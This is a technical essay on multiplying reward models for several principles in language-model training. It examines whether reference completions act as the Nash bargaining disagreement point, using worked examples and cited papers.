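# Reference completions as the implicit disagreement point when reward models are multiplied

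## Reward models for several principles and the Nash bargaining solution

Developers usually train a language model to follow several principles at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, and each principle can have its own scoring model. To combine the scores, some training methods measure how much better a completion (the model's response to a prompt) does than a reference completion under each principle, convert each difference into a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the results. The formula resembles the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation between two people. Nash's rule measures gains from a disagreement point, the payoffs the two people get if they reach no agreement. If the resemblance holds, the reference completion serves as the disagreement point, and whoever picks the reference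 also influences which principle prevails.

Principles can conflict on an ordinary-looking request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a prompt that asks for the electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The person asking may be preparing a fireworks display or planning to cause harm, and the wording doesn't show which. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full, but it refused outright when the same request was reworded to sound more suspicious. GPT-5 instead withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards for fireworks displays and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment supplier.

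The full answer ranks first for helpfulness to the person asking but last for harmlessness, so a developer has to decide which answer to train the model to give. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a training reward that multiplied two scores from 0 to 1, one from a reward model for safety and the other from a reward model for helpfulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the guarded answer 0.6 for both, and the flat refusal 0.1 and 1.0. Adding the scores gives 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, so the full answer gets the highest reward. Multiplying them gives 0.30, 0.36 and 0.10, so the guarded answer does, because a low score under either principle keeps the product low.

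OpenAI's scales have a fixed minimum, with a safety score of 0 meaning a severe or definite policy violation. Reward models fit to human comparisons have no such fixed point.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to completion y of prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on pairs of completions that people have compared. In the survey's running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. The label records which answer the annotator preferred but not how good either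 one was.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to scores. For a fixed prompt,

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each completion an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a deficit of 2 gives 12%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs.

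Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Add any constant C to both and it cancels:

(r(y) + C) − (r(y') + C) = r(y) − r(y').

Rewards of 5 and 3 therefore fit the data as well as rewards of 105 and 103, or of −1 and −3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states in a lemma that the constant added to the rewards can also differ between prompts without changing any predicted comparison. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot determine where zero lies. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier developers shifted rewards to average zero on each prompt, but that shift is a convention, adopted to reduce variance.

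The unit of reward is less arbitrary than the zero, because a lead of one unit always corresponds to odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1. But the unit still depends on how consistently the annotators choose. Liu and colleagues describe extended models that multiply the difference in rewards by an annotator's reliability, β. In these models, doubling β and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged.

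When there are several principles, each one's reward model lacks a meaningful zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained one reward model on comparisons for helpfulness and another on comparisons for harmlessness. Each model's rewards include an arbitrary constant for every prompt, so a completion that gets a reward of 3 from both is not necessarily equally good in the two respects, or good in either.

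### Training a model towards a reward

Once a developer has a reward, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce completions that score well. The standard objective, for a prompt x, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[u(x, y)] − γ KL(π ‖ π0).

A policy assigns a probability to each completion the model might produce. The reference policy π0 is the model before reinforcement learning, and π is the policy being trained. The utility u(x, y) is the quantity the developer wants to be high, either a raw reward or a function of one or more rewards. E denotes the average over completions y drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average under π of log(π(y)/π0(y)). It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The positive number γ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π0. Developers average the whole expression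 over many prompts.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring completion, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty also limits how far the policy can drift towards completions that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

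The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(u(y)/γ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all completions, Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives γ log Z − γ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

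If π0 gives two completions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second has a utility 2 higher than the first, training with γ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second by e², about 7.4, and raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.65. With γ = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.93, and with γ = 4 it rises only to 0.29. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

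The arbitrary constant does not affect the policy here, because adding C to every utility multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, e^(C/γ). Rafailov and colleagues state this as a second lemma. The same holds for a weighted sum of raw rewards, since their constants add up to a single constant. A developer who adds rewards can therefore ignore where their zeros lie, but a high reward under one principle can then make up for a poor reward under another. The zeros do matter when rewards are multiplied, or when each reward goes through a non-linear transformation before adding, such as the log-sigmoid that Wang and colleagues use.

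### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way to their mutual benefit and asked what each should expect to get. The payoffs in his theory are utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences over outcomes and lotteries between them. These preferences determine a utility function except for its scale and zero point, so if u represents them, au + b does too, for any positive a and any b.

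The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement, or some lottery over agreements, can produce. Lotteries make the set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that it is compact (bounded, with its edge included), which guarantees that a maximum exists. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points where neither party can gain without the other losing. The disagreement point d = (d1, d2) gives the payoffs if the two do not cooperate. Preferences alone do not determine where a person's utility scale has its zero, so Nash placed it at the disagreement point.

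Nash then required four things of a solution:

- Pareto efficiency: no feasible point gives both parties more.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the parties leaves the whole problem unchanged, they receive equal payoffs.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the solution, and the disagreement point stays put, the solution stays put too.
- Scale invariance: replacing a party's utility u by au + b, with a positive, does not change the agreement.

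Nash built the last condition into his definition of utility, and later authors list it as a separate axiom. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) include the disagreement point in the symmetry condition, which then applies only when d1 = d2. The axiom therefore does not require equal payoffs for two parties with identical opportunities but unequal fallbacks.

Exactly one rule meets all four requirements. It selects the feasible point that maximises the Nash product,

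(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

among the points that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. Nash's proof is brief. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between such a point and (1, 1) could achieve a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2. For the square, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives carries that choice over to the original, smaller set.

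In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The disagreement point is determined by the situation, since each keeps what he has if they do not trade.

A party gets a better deal when its own fallback improves and the other's stays the same. Suppose two parties divide 100 euros, with utility equal to money, and the first receives a. If both get nothing without an agreement, the product a(100 − a) is largest at a = 50, so they split the money equally. If the first party would instead receive 20 euros without an agreement, the product becomes (a − 20)(100 − a), which is largest at a = 60. Each party gains 40 euros over its fallback, and the first gets 10 euros more than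 before, even though the fallback is never used. If both fallbacks rise to 20, the split returns to 50–50.

### Weights, and moral theories as parties

Some applications call for parties of unequal standing. The weighted Nash solution maximises

(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2,

where the weights p1 and p2 are positive and sum to one. In the division of 100 euros, each party receives its fallback plus a share of the remaining money equal to its weight. With no fallbacks and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the parties get 60 and 40 euros. Equal weights and a 20-euro fallback for the first party gave the same split, so the outcome alone cannot reveal whether a party had more weight or a better fallback.

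The curvature of a utility function can have a similar effect. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) divides a pie between a party whose utility is its share and a risk-averse party whose utility is the square root of its share. The unweighted solution gives the first party two thirds. The square root acts as an exponent of one half, so weights of 2 to 1 would produce the same division between two parties with linear utility.

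*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the weighted solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the parties, and each theory's exponent is the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence doesn't change the solution, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

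One of their examples has the same structure as the pyrotechnics prompt. Option A gives two theories payoffs of 1 and 0, option C gives them 0 and 1, and option B gives both 0.7. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the weighted solution selects B for any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7. Outside that range, it selects a lottery between B and the more credible theory's top option. When a compromise is nearly as good as each theory's top option, the solution therefore selects it for a wide range of weights, at least with this disagreement point.

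### Bargaining and equilibrium

Several methods for aligning language models are named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict which of two completions people would prefer, without scoring each one separately. They then define a game between two policies in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its completion to the other's. The method seeks a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without retraining. It samples several completions, estimates the preference between every pair and computes an equilibrium distribution over the sample.

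The players in these games are competing policies, whereas the parties to the bargain here are principles. The two players' payoffs also always sum to one, so they have no joint surplus to divide and no use for a disagreement point.

### The missing fallback

Bargaining methods need a disagreement point, and machine-learning researchers have chosen it in different ways. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes an approach to multi-task learning that treats the tasks as players bargaining over the next change to the model's parameters. The disagreement point is zero, meaning no change. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adapts such a method, Nash-MTL, to language models with several rewards. At each training step, the algorithm weights each reward's gradient by approximately the reciprocal of that reward's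 gain from the combined step, which is the condition for maximising the product of the gains.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) combines Nash equilibrium with Nash bargaining. A competitive phase first finds an equilibrium among several losses, and the loss levels at that equilibrium then become the disagreement point for a cooperative phase.

Both approaches use a fallback that could happen in training, either leaving the parameters where they are or letting the objectives compete. There is no comparable outcome when helpfulness and harmlessness are standards for a single completion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt met the same difficulty with moral theories. They write that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They still need a disagreement point, because it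 rules out any option that leaves a party worse off than disagreement and strengthens a party that has little to gain from a deal. They consider several candidates, including the worst available payoff for each theory and the expected result of letting a randomly drawn theory decide. Garrido-Merchán writes that the fallback is something a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit".

When the parties are principles, and a method scores each completion against a reference completion, the natural candidate for the disagreement point is the reference reward, the score that each principle's reward model gives to the reference. For the pyrotechnics prompt, a developer might use a flat refusal as the reference, or the answer that the model would have given before reinforcement learning. A refusal would have a high reference reward for harmlessness and a low one for helpfulness, and a full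 answer would have the reverse.

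## Why a product of rewards needs a baseline and how reference completions supply it

The arbitrary constant in a learned reward doesn't affect how completions rank when a developer adds rewards, but it can when the developer multiplies them. Suppose a helpfulness model gives completions A and B rewards of 5 and 3, while a harmlessness model gives them 1 and 2. The sums are 6 and 5, so A ranks first, but the products are 5 and 6, so B ranks first. Adding 3 to both harmlessness rewards leaves B ahead by 1 on harmlessness, so the model predicts the same comparisons as before. The sums become 9 and 8, and A still ranks first. But the products become 20 and 15, so A now ranks first by product too.

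Multiplying out the brackets shows why. With constants a and b added to the two rewards,

(r1 + a)(r2 + b) = r1·r2 + b·r1 + a·r2 + ab.

The last term is the same for every completion, but the middle two vary. Adding b to the harmlessness reward gives helpfulness an extra weight of b, and adding a to the helpfulness reward gives harmlessness an extra weight of a. If both constants are large, the middle terms outweigh r1·r2, and the product ranks completions almost as a weighted sum would.

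Negative rewards are a worse problem. If we subtract 6 from all the rewards above, the products for A and B become 5 and 12. A poor completion whose rewards were 1 and 0 now has rewards of −5 and −6, and their product of 30 is the highest of the three.

### Baselines that leave the optimum unchanged

Many training methods subtract a baseline from the reward, and the choice of baseline often doesn't affect the ideal policy. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several completions of each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and average their rewards. During training, they subtract this average, b(x), from the reward of each new completion. Since b(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels from the KL-penalised solution. The averages also cancel if a developer with several principles subtracts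 a separate average from each reward before adding the rewards together.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless expect the baseline to do more than shift the reward's zero point. In a simplified setting where every reward is 0 or 1, they prove that the expected difference between the new reward and the baseline shrinks as the reward model's error rates rise. They conclude that prompts on which the reward model is unreliable have less influence on training. But the expected difference is the expected new reward minus the expected baseline, and the policy being trained affects only the expected new reward. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't change which policy is best, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds.

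Subtracting a baseline can make reinforcement learning less noisy. Training samples completions and adjusts the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Rewards of 101 and 103 push both completions up strongly, and the small difference between the pushes emerges only over many samples. Subtracting 102 turns the rewards into −1 and +1, so a single sample already moves the policy in the right direction. The average update stays the same, because the probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on all of them has no net effect. In human evaluations on harmlessness prompts, Shen and colleagues report that their method won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 14.7%, with the rest tied. Their implementation also divided rewards by a running standard deviation. Removing differences between prompts could shrink that deviation, which would enlarge the rewards relative to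 the KL penalty and change the effective γ.

A reference completion can also serve as a baseline that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that subtracted the reward of a human-written completion. They interpret this reward as a one-sample estimate of γ log Z, the normalising term in the KL solution, and subtracting it steadies the updates. Replacing the human's completion with a worse one would change how noisy training is, but not the optimal policy.

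Dividing rewards, unlike subtracting a baseline, can erase differences in scale between groups. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of completions for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two groups of two completions, one with total rewards of 0 and 1 and the other with 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean alone gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), which preserves the larger gap in the second group. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes the groups identical. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them. This keeps more combinations of rewards distinct, but it also makes the relative weight of each principle depend on how much its rewards vary. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO's standard form does not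 lead to logarithmic pooling, the exponential form of the KL-penalised solution.

### Rules that need a zero

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies how to choose one policy for several agents with different reward functions. An agent's best policy stays the same if its reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, so even perfect observation of its behaviour cannot reveal a or b. Alamdari et al. object to maximising the sum of rewards because doubling one agent's reward can change which policy is chosen. They extend the objection to rules that maximise Nash welfare, the product of the agents' payoffs, or egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off agent.

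Rescaling one reward can change which completion has the higher sum, but not which has the higher product. In the opening example, tripling the harmlessness rewards changes the sums from 6 and 5 to 8 and 9, which puts B ahead. The products go from 5 and 6 to 15 and 18, so B stays ahead. Adding a constant to a reward can reverse the order of the products but not the sums. Subtracting a disagreement payoff from each reward before multiplying preserves the order of the products under both changes, provided the developer measures that payoff on the same scale as the reward.

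A developer without a disagreement payoff can fix the constant by assumption. Suppose several groups of people each have a reward function

R(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) + C0.

Here φ is a vector describing the prompt and completion, such as a language model's internal representation of them, and θ is a vector of weights estimated from one group's comparisons. If the length of θ never exceeds B and the length of φ never exceeds L, then θ·φ lies between −BL and BL. Any C0 above BL keeps every reward positive, and the developer can then look for the policy with the highest Nash welfare across the groups.

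C0 cancels from every comparison, so the data cannot show which value is right, but the choice of C0 can change which policy has the higher product. Let BL be 1, and suppose that before C0 is added, policy A gives two groups average payoffs of 0.9 and −0.5, while policy B gives both 0.1. With C0 = 1.1, the products are 1.20 for A and 1.44 for B. With C0 = 3, they are 9.75 for A and 9.61 for B. On the original scale, the product multiplies the groups' gains over −C0, a payoff lower than any completion can give. As C0 increases, the product ranks policies more as the sum of payoffs would, and A has the higher sum. A proof that a training algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy therefore concerns the optimum for one chosen C0.

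The same ambiguity affects other ways of combining rewards. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) trains groups of reward models on the same comparisons, in the hope that their errors will differ. Averaging their rewards is safe because the constants combine into a single constant. Taking the minimum or median is not safe, since a model may give a completion the lowest reward only because its constant is low. The paper calls these statistics "meaningless" when the constants differ. It therefore adds a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair towards zero. This places zero roughly halfway between the two rewards in a typical pair, so the baseline depends on which completions the annotators saw.

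Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single completions, such as "toxic" or "factual", do not have this problem because the labels determine where zero lies.

### Deriving the transformation for one principle

Wang and colleagues use a reference completion to set the zero point, and they derive their formula from a stated goal. They start from the fact that any increasing transformation of a reward preserves its ranking of completions, but training on the transformed reward can produce a different policy. Choosing a transformation therefore requires some account of what the trained policy should look like. Korbak and colleagues had already separated this question of which distribution over completions a developer wants from how to approximate that distribution in training.

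Let G equal 1 if a completion is good and 0 if it isn't. People can disagree about the same completion, so p(G = 1 | x, y) is a probability. Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to produce completions as the original model would, on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y) p(G = 1 | x, y).

A developer could sample from it by drawing completions from the original model and discarding those a judge rejects. If the original model gives two completions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the judge accepts them 30% and 90% of the time, the accepted copies make up 0.24 and 0.18 of all draws. Among accepted completions, the second one's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case of a system that must never use a curse word. The judge then rejects every completion that contains one and accepts all the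 others, which keep their relative probabilities.

To make the strength of the adjustment variable, Wang and colleagues raise the acceptance probability to the power 1/γ:

π_target(y) ∝ π0(y) p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

Setting γ = 0.5 squares the probability, as if each completion had to pass two independent judgements. The second completion's probability then rises to 0.69.

The solution to the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π0(y) exp(u(y)/γ). The two expressions agree when exp(u/γ) equals p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by γ gives

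u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y).

The remaining step is to express this probability in terms of the reward. If annotators had labelled single completions as good or bad, the reward model could output the log-odds of "good", and the probability would be σ(r). Comparisons do not support that reading, because only differences between their rewards predict anything. Wang and colleagues therefore define a good completion as one that annotators would prefer to a chosen reference completion. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability of that preference, and the utility becomes

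u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference reward. This is their first theorem. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the resulting policy is exactly the target. A constant C(x) added to every reward for a prompt is also added to the reference reward, so it cancels.

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe a good completion as one whose reward exceeds the reference reward. The theorem uses a softer standard, under which a completion with exactly the reference reward has an even chance of being good and one slightly below it has almost the same chance. A strict threshold would set the utility to 0 above the reference and minus infinity below it, so training would amount to filtering.

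Write z for the centred reward, r − r_ref. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the chance that annotators prefer the reference:

| Centred reward z | Win probability σ(z) | Utility log σ(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

A one-unit gain in reward raises the utility by almost one unit when a completion is well below the reference, but by almost nothing when it is well above. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two completions that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their odds of beating it are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on the raw reward with γ = 1 multiplies the ratio of the second completion's probability to the first's by 999/99, about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies that ratio by 0.999/0.99, about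 1.01. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two completions, and that a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish them reliably.

But the two methods nearly agree on completions that rarely beat the reference. Going from a completion that beats the reference with probability 0.01 to one that beats it with probability 0.1 multiplies the relative probability by 11 under the raw reward and by 10 under the transformed reward.

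The reference therefore sets the reward level above which further gains count for less. Suppose two completions have rewards of 0 and 2. With a reference reward of −3, their win probabilities are 0.953 and 0.993, and training with γ = 1 raises the better one's relative probability by only 4%. With a reference reward of 5, the win probabilities are 0.007 and 0.047, and the relative probability rises about sevenfold. Without the sigmoid, subtracting either reference reward from the raw rewards would give the same factor, e², or about 7.4. The subtraction that Shen and colleagues use changes the ideal policy only when it is done inside a sigmoid.

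In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep the sigmoid but drop the logarithm, using the win probability itself as the reward, to bound the reward and keep training stable. When they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, centred versions of the sigmoid and a similar S-shaped function achieved higher win rates than uncentred ones. They attribute this to the policy starting as a copy of the model that produced the references, so that its centred rewards begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Dropping the logarithm also weakens the pressure to improve very poor completions. Raising the win probability from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the relative probability by e^0.09, about 1.09, compared with 10 under the log-sigmoid.

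### Being good under every principle at once

For several principles, Wang and colleagues let G1, G2 and so on indicate whether a completion is good under each one. The goal is now to sample from the original model on condition that every indicator equals 1, which they describe as a logical AND. The same matching argument gives

u(x, y) = log p(G1 = 1 and G2 = 1 and … | x, y).

The reward models do not determine this probability, since each one predicts judgements under a single principle. If a completion is good under each of two principles with probability 0.5, the chance that it is good under both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, once the prompt and completion are fixed, the judgements under different principles are independent. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and the utility is the log-sigmoid sum:

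u(x, y) = log σ(r1 − r1_ref) + log σ(r2 − r2_ref) + …

This is their second theorem. It allows a different reference completion for each principle.

Their example compares two completions. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 under both principles. The second beats it with probability 0.45 under one and 0.99 under the other. Summing the raw rewards multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first completion and 0.818 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the two tie exactly. The products of the win probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45. With γ = 1, training on the log-sigmoid sum therefore favours the first completion over the second by a factor of about 1.8, relative to the original model.

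Weighting the raw rewards would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose a third completion has the second one's probabilities in reverse, 0.99 and 0.45. Equal weights produce a three-way tie, and any unequal weights rank one of the lopsided completions above the balanced one.

Taking logarithms before adding also matters, because it ranks completions by the product of their win probabilities rather than the sum. A completion with win probabilities of 0.05 and 0.99 has a higher sum than one with 0.5 and 0.5 (1.04 versus 1.00) but a lower product (about 0.05 versus 0.25).

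The independence assumption concerns only how judgements vary when different people judge the same completion. It can still hold if, across all the completions a model might produce, the helpful ones are often the harmful ones. In the example above, the first completion wins however the judgements are related, because its chance of being good under both principles must lie between 0.80 and 0.90, while the second's must lie between 0.44 and 0.45.

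In other cases the assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the annotators read the pyrotechnics prompt as a question about a fireworks display, and the other half suspect an attack. The first half accept the full answer under each principle with probability 0.9, and the second half with probability 0.1. The average for each principle is 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But the probability that a given annotator accepts the answer under both principles is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41. If every annotator accepts the guarded answer with probability 0.6 under each principle, independently, its product and its joint probability are both 0.36. The log-sigmoid sum therefore ranks the guarded answer higher, although a given annotator is more likely to accept the full answer under both principles.

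Dependence between the two judgements is harmless if it multiplies the joint probability of every completion for a prompt by the same factor, because that factor cancels like any other constant. Here it multiplies the full answer's joint probability by 1.64 and leaves the guarded answer's unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained their two reward models on separate datasets, each labelled for only one of the properties, so their labels can't be used to measure directly how the judgements vary together.

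Overlapping principles cause a similar problem. If a developer adds a "safety" principle that always agrees with harmlessness, the chance of satisfying every principle stays the same, but the log-sigmoid sum includes the harmlessness judgement twice, which squares the win probability for harmlessness. Splitting a moral theory does not have this effect in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining method.

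Wang and colleagues derive the product from the independence assumption, not from Nash's axioms, and do not present their rule as a bargain. In their derivation, the reference defines what counts as good under a principle. Their goal is to satisfy every property, which they contrast with earlier work by Bakker and colleagues, who adapted social welfare schemes to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *Reward Model Aggregation*, a workshop abstract by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, likewise describes combining rewards through "logical operations" and stresses the importance of proper reference values.

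## Whether the reference completion is really the disagreement point

Nash subtracts each party's disagreement payoff from its utility and multiplies the differences. The log-sigmoid sum instead subtracts the reference reward inside a sigmoid, so the reference completion is not the disagreement point. Raising a principle's reference reward still helps that principle, much as a better fallback helps a bargainer. The derivations below are original analysis, not published results.

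### The disagreement payoff is zero

Let p1 and p2 be a completion's win probabilities under two principles, and treat each one as that principle's utility. The log-sigmoid sum ranks completions by p1 × p2, which is the same as

(p1 − 0)(p2 − 0).

Multiplying the two win probabilities against the reference gives a Nash product with a disagreement payoff of 0 for both principles. The disagreement point would therefore be a completion that annotators always judge worse than the reference. It isn't the reference itself, which has a win probability of 1/2 under each principle and so a product of 1/4 rather than 0.

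No real completion has a win probability of exactly 0, because that would require a reward of minus infinity. The disagreement point (0, 0) is therefore outside the feasible set, although Garrido-Merchán's definition of a bargaining problem requires it to be inside. This mismatch is harmless, because adding an imaginary completion with payoffs of (0, 0), along with all lotteries that include it, never raises the maximum product.

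The reference instead sets the scale on which utility is measured. Suppose three completions have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 under one principle. With a reference reward of 0, their win probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so most of the improvement comes between the first and second completions. With a reference reward of 4, they are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and most of the improvement comes between the second and third. A party with these probabilities as its utilities would prefer the middle completion to a coin flip between the other two when the reference reward is 0 (0.88 against an average of 0.74), but would prefer the coin flip when it is 4 (0.26 against 0.12). Moving the reference therefore changes a party's attitude to gambles, which moving a disagreement point does not do.

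The identity by itself is also weak evidence of a bargain, since any sum is the logarithm of a product. For example, the sum of raw rewards, r1 + r2, is the logarithm of e^r1 × e^r2, which is also a Nash product if e^r is the utility and 0 is the disagreement payoff. The bargaining interpretation therefore depends on whether win probability is a reasonable utility for a principle.

### Moving the disagreement point to the reference

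A developer who wants the reference to be the disagreement point can subtract its payoff before multiplying. If utility is win probability, the gain is p − 1/2. Doubling it doesn't affect any ranking and gives

2p − 1 = (1 − e^(−z))/(1 + e^(−z)) = tanh(z/2),

where z is the centred reward and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If utility is the reward itself, the gain is simply z. There are then three objectives to compare: the product of p, the product of 2p − 1, and the product of z.

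The products of gains need a restriction, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Nash's own restriction, that no party may end up below its disagreement payoff, is called individual rationality. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* applies a strict version to machine learning, searching among parameter settings that improve every loss relative to its disagreement level. The log-sigmoid sum has no such requirement. The lopsided completion below comes from Wang and colleagues' example, and the modest one is invented:

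| Completion | p1, p2 | Product of p | Product of 2p − 1 | Product of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Lopsided | 0.45, 0.99 | 0.45 | excluded | excluded |

The log-sigmoid sum ranks the lopsided completion above the modest one, even though the modest one beats the reference under both principles. The lopsided completion is more likely than not to lose to the reference under the first principle. Both products of gains select the modest completion.

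The reference still gives each principle some protection if it is one of the candidate completions. With two principles, a completion can outrank it only if p1 × p2 exceeds 1/4, so both win probabilities must be above 1/4. With n principles, the reference's product is 1/2^n, and each win probability must be above that. Adding principles therefore weakens the protection for each one. With four, the lower bound is 1/16, or a centred reward of about −2.7.

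Individual rationality can also be too strict. If the reference is a flat refusal and no completion scores higher for harmlessness, none can improve on it under both principles. Nash excluded such cases, but the log-sigmoid sum still ranks the available completions.

The reference rewards may not describe a possible completion. If each principle has its own reference, a developer could use a refusal for harmlessness and a thorough answer for helpfulness. Perhaps no completion or lottery over completions achieves both rewards. The same can happen when the references are quantiles. If each reference reward is the median for the starting model, half of the model's completions fall below the reference under each principle, so between half and all of them fall below at least one reference. The share is higher when the rewards conflict, as they did in Wang and colleagues' starting model. The logarithm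 of a product of gains is undefined for these completions, so a training method would need another rule for scoring them.

### Marginal weights and vetoes

The three objectives also differ in how much they reward a small improvement under one principle. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and the slope of each term with respect to z is the marginal weight of that principle:

- For log σ(z), the slope is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z).
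- For log tanh(z/2), it is 1/(2 sinh(z/2) cosh(z/2)), which simplifies to 1/sinh(z).
- For log z, it is 1/z.

Here sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and cosh(z) is the same expression with a plus sign.

| Centred reward z | Product of p: σ(−z) | Product of 2p − 1: 1/sinh(z) | Product of z: 1/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | excluded | excluded |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.851 | 1 |
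| 3 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.333 |

Only the ratio between two principles' weights matters for ranking. Suppose a completion has a centred reward of 0.1 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness. Under the log-sigmoid sum, a small gain in harmlessness offsets a loss of helpfulness 10 times as large. The factor is 30 under the product of raw gains and 100 under the product of 2p − 1.

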